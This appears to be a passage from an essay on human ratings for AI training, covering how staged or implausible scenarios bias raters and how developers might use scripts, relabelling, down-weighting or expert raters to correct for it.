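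A consequentiality script suits raters better because a developer can write one without saying which direction the effect runs. The developer could truthfully tell raters that their ratings will train a model that many people use, which Katya's employer never told her. Economists' results suggest that this might make raters more careful. In a survey of 927 French residents about tourism, Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat found that those who believed more strongly that their answers would have consequences engaged more with the questions and gave lower values. But the people who held this belief more strongly may have differed in other ways too.

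The script could also introduce a bias. Haghani and colleagues cite a study of renewable energy in which people who thought the survey would influence policy were willing to pay more, while those who thought they might actually have to pay were willing to pay less. Raters would be told only that their answers have influence, because they never pay for the locksmith. Some raters who are told that millions of people will use the model may picture a burglar among them and favor refusals more often. Before adopting a script, a developer should run the audit with and without it and check whether ratings of the staged and ordinary versions move closer together, because a change in the overall share of refusals would not by itself show that the script works.

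Other scripts have a weaker record. Three of four choice experiments found no change in respondents' willingness to pay when they swore to answer honestly. Giving people a night to think lowered stated values by up to about 40% in some health surveys, but in a study of payments for better hygiene it moved answers further from what people later did. Haghani and colleagues conclude that no single method works in every case and that researchers should choose one that fits the likely cause. For example, an oath can't help if a rater is already honest but doesn't believe the gas leak is real.

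### Keeping rare and dangerous cases

Screening cases for plausibility can remove a disproportionate number of dangerous ones, a loss that a realism score doesn't show. Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases, 50 of which concern rare emergencies or attacks, and a plausibility cut-off removes 10% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the dangerous ones. That leaves 855 ordinary cases and 20 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share falls from 5% to 2.3%, and the remaining 20 will be the mildest. Setting λ in ReQueST's formula involves the same compromise, since a high value favours queries that look like ordinary experience.

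Rewriting an artificial-seeming scenario is often the best alternative to deleting it. If the developer wants to know whether an emergency justifies helping a stranger with a lock, a child locked in a hot car would test this as well as a leaking gas cylinder, and more raters have heard of it happening. Rewriting doesn't work when the developer needs to test the strange scenario itself. For example, a user may one day tell a model that only an insult can stop a bomb, and the developer needs to know how the model will respond.

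The developer can also keep such cases and label them. An evaluation can then report results for believable and unbelievable scenarios separately, so that successes in one group don't offset failures in the other. In training, the developer can give doubtful ratings less weight. Suppose a reward model treats the ordinary and staged shed questions as the same. It learns from 100 ordinary ratings, 60% of which favor the refusal, and 300 staged ratings, 75% of which do. With equal weights, it learns a 71% preference for the refusal. If each staged rating counts a tenth as much as an ordinary one, it learns a 63% preference.

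Giving staged ratings less weight works here only because there are also ordinary ratings. If every rating of a certain danger comes from a staged case, giving them all a tenth of the weight leaves the share at 75%. The reward model will learn that share more slowly, or rely more on what it has learned from other topics, but the ratings contain nothing that would correct it. This is usually the case with rare dangers. Removing inconsistent raters would also help least there, because they may not be the ones whom staging affects.

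For those cases, using expert raters makes more sense. A firefighter, for example, knows how long a child can survive in a shed full of gas. Experts are expensive, but there are few cases. Three experts spending five minutes each on 200 cases would cost $20,000 at the attorney's rate of $400 an hour. The experts should go through the audit as well, because a firefighter who has never encountered a case involving a father, a gas cylinder and a locked shed may be especially quick to say that it couldn't happen.
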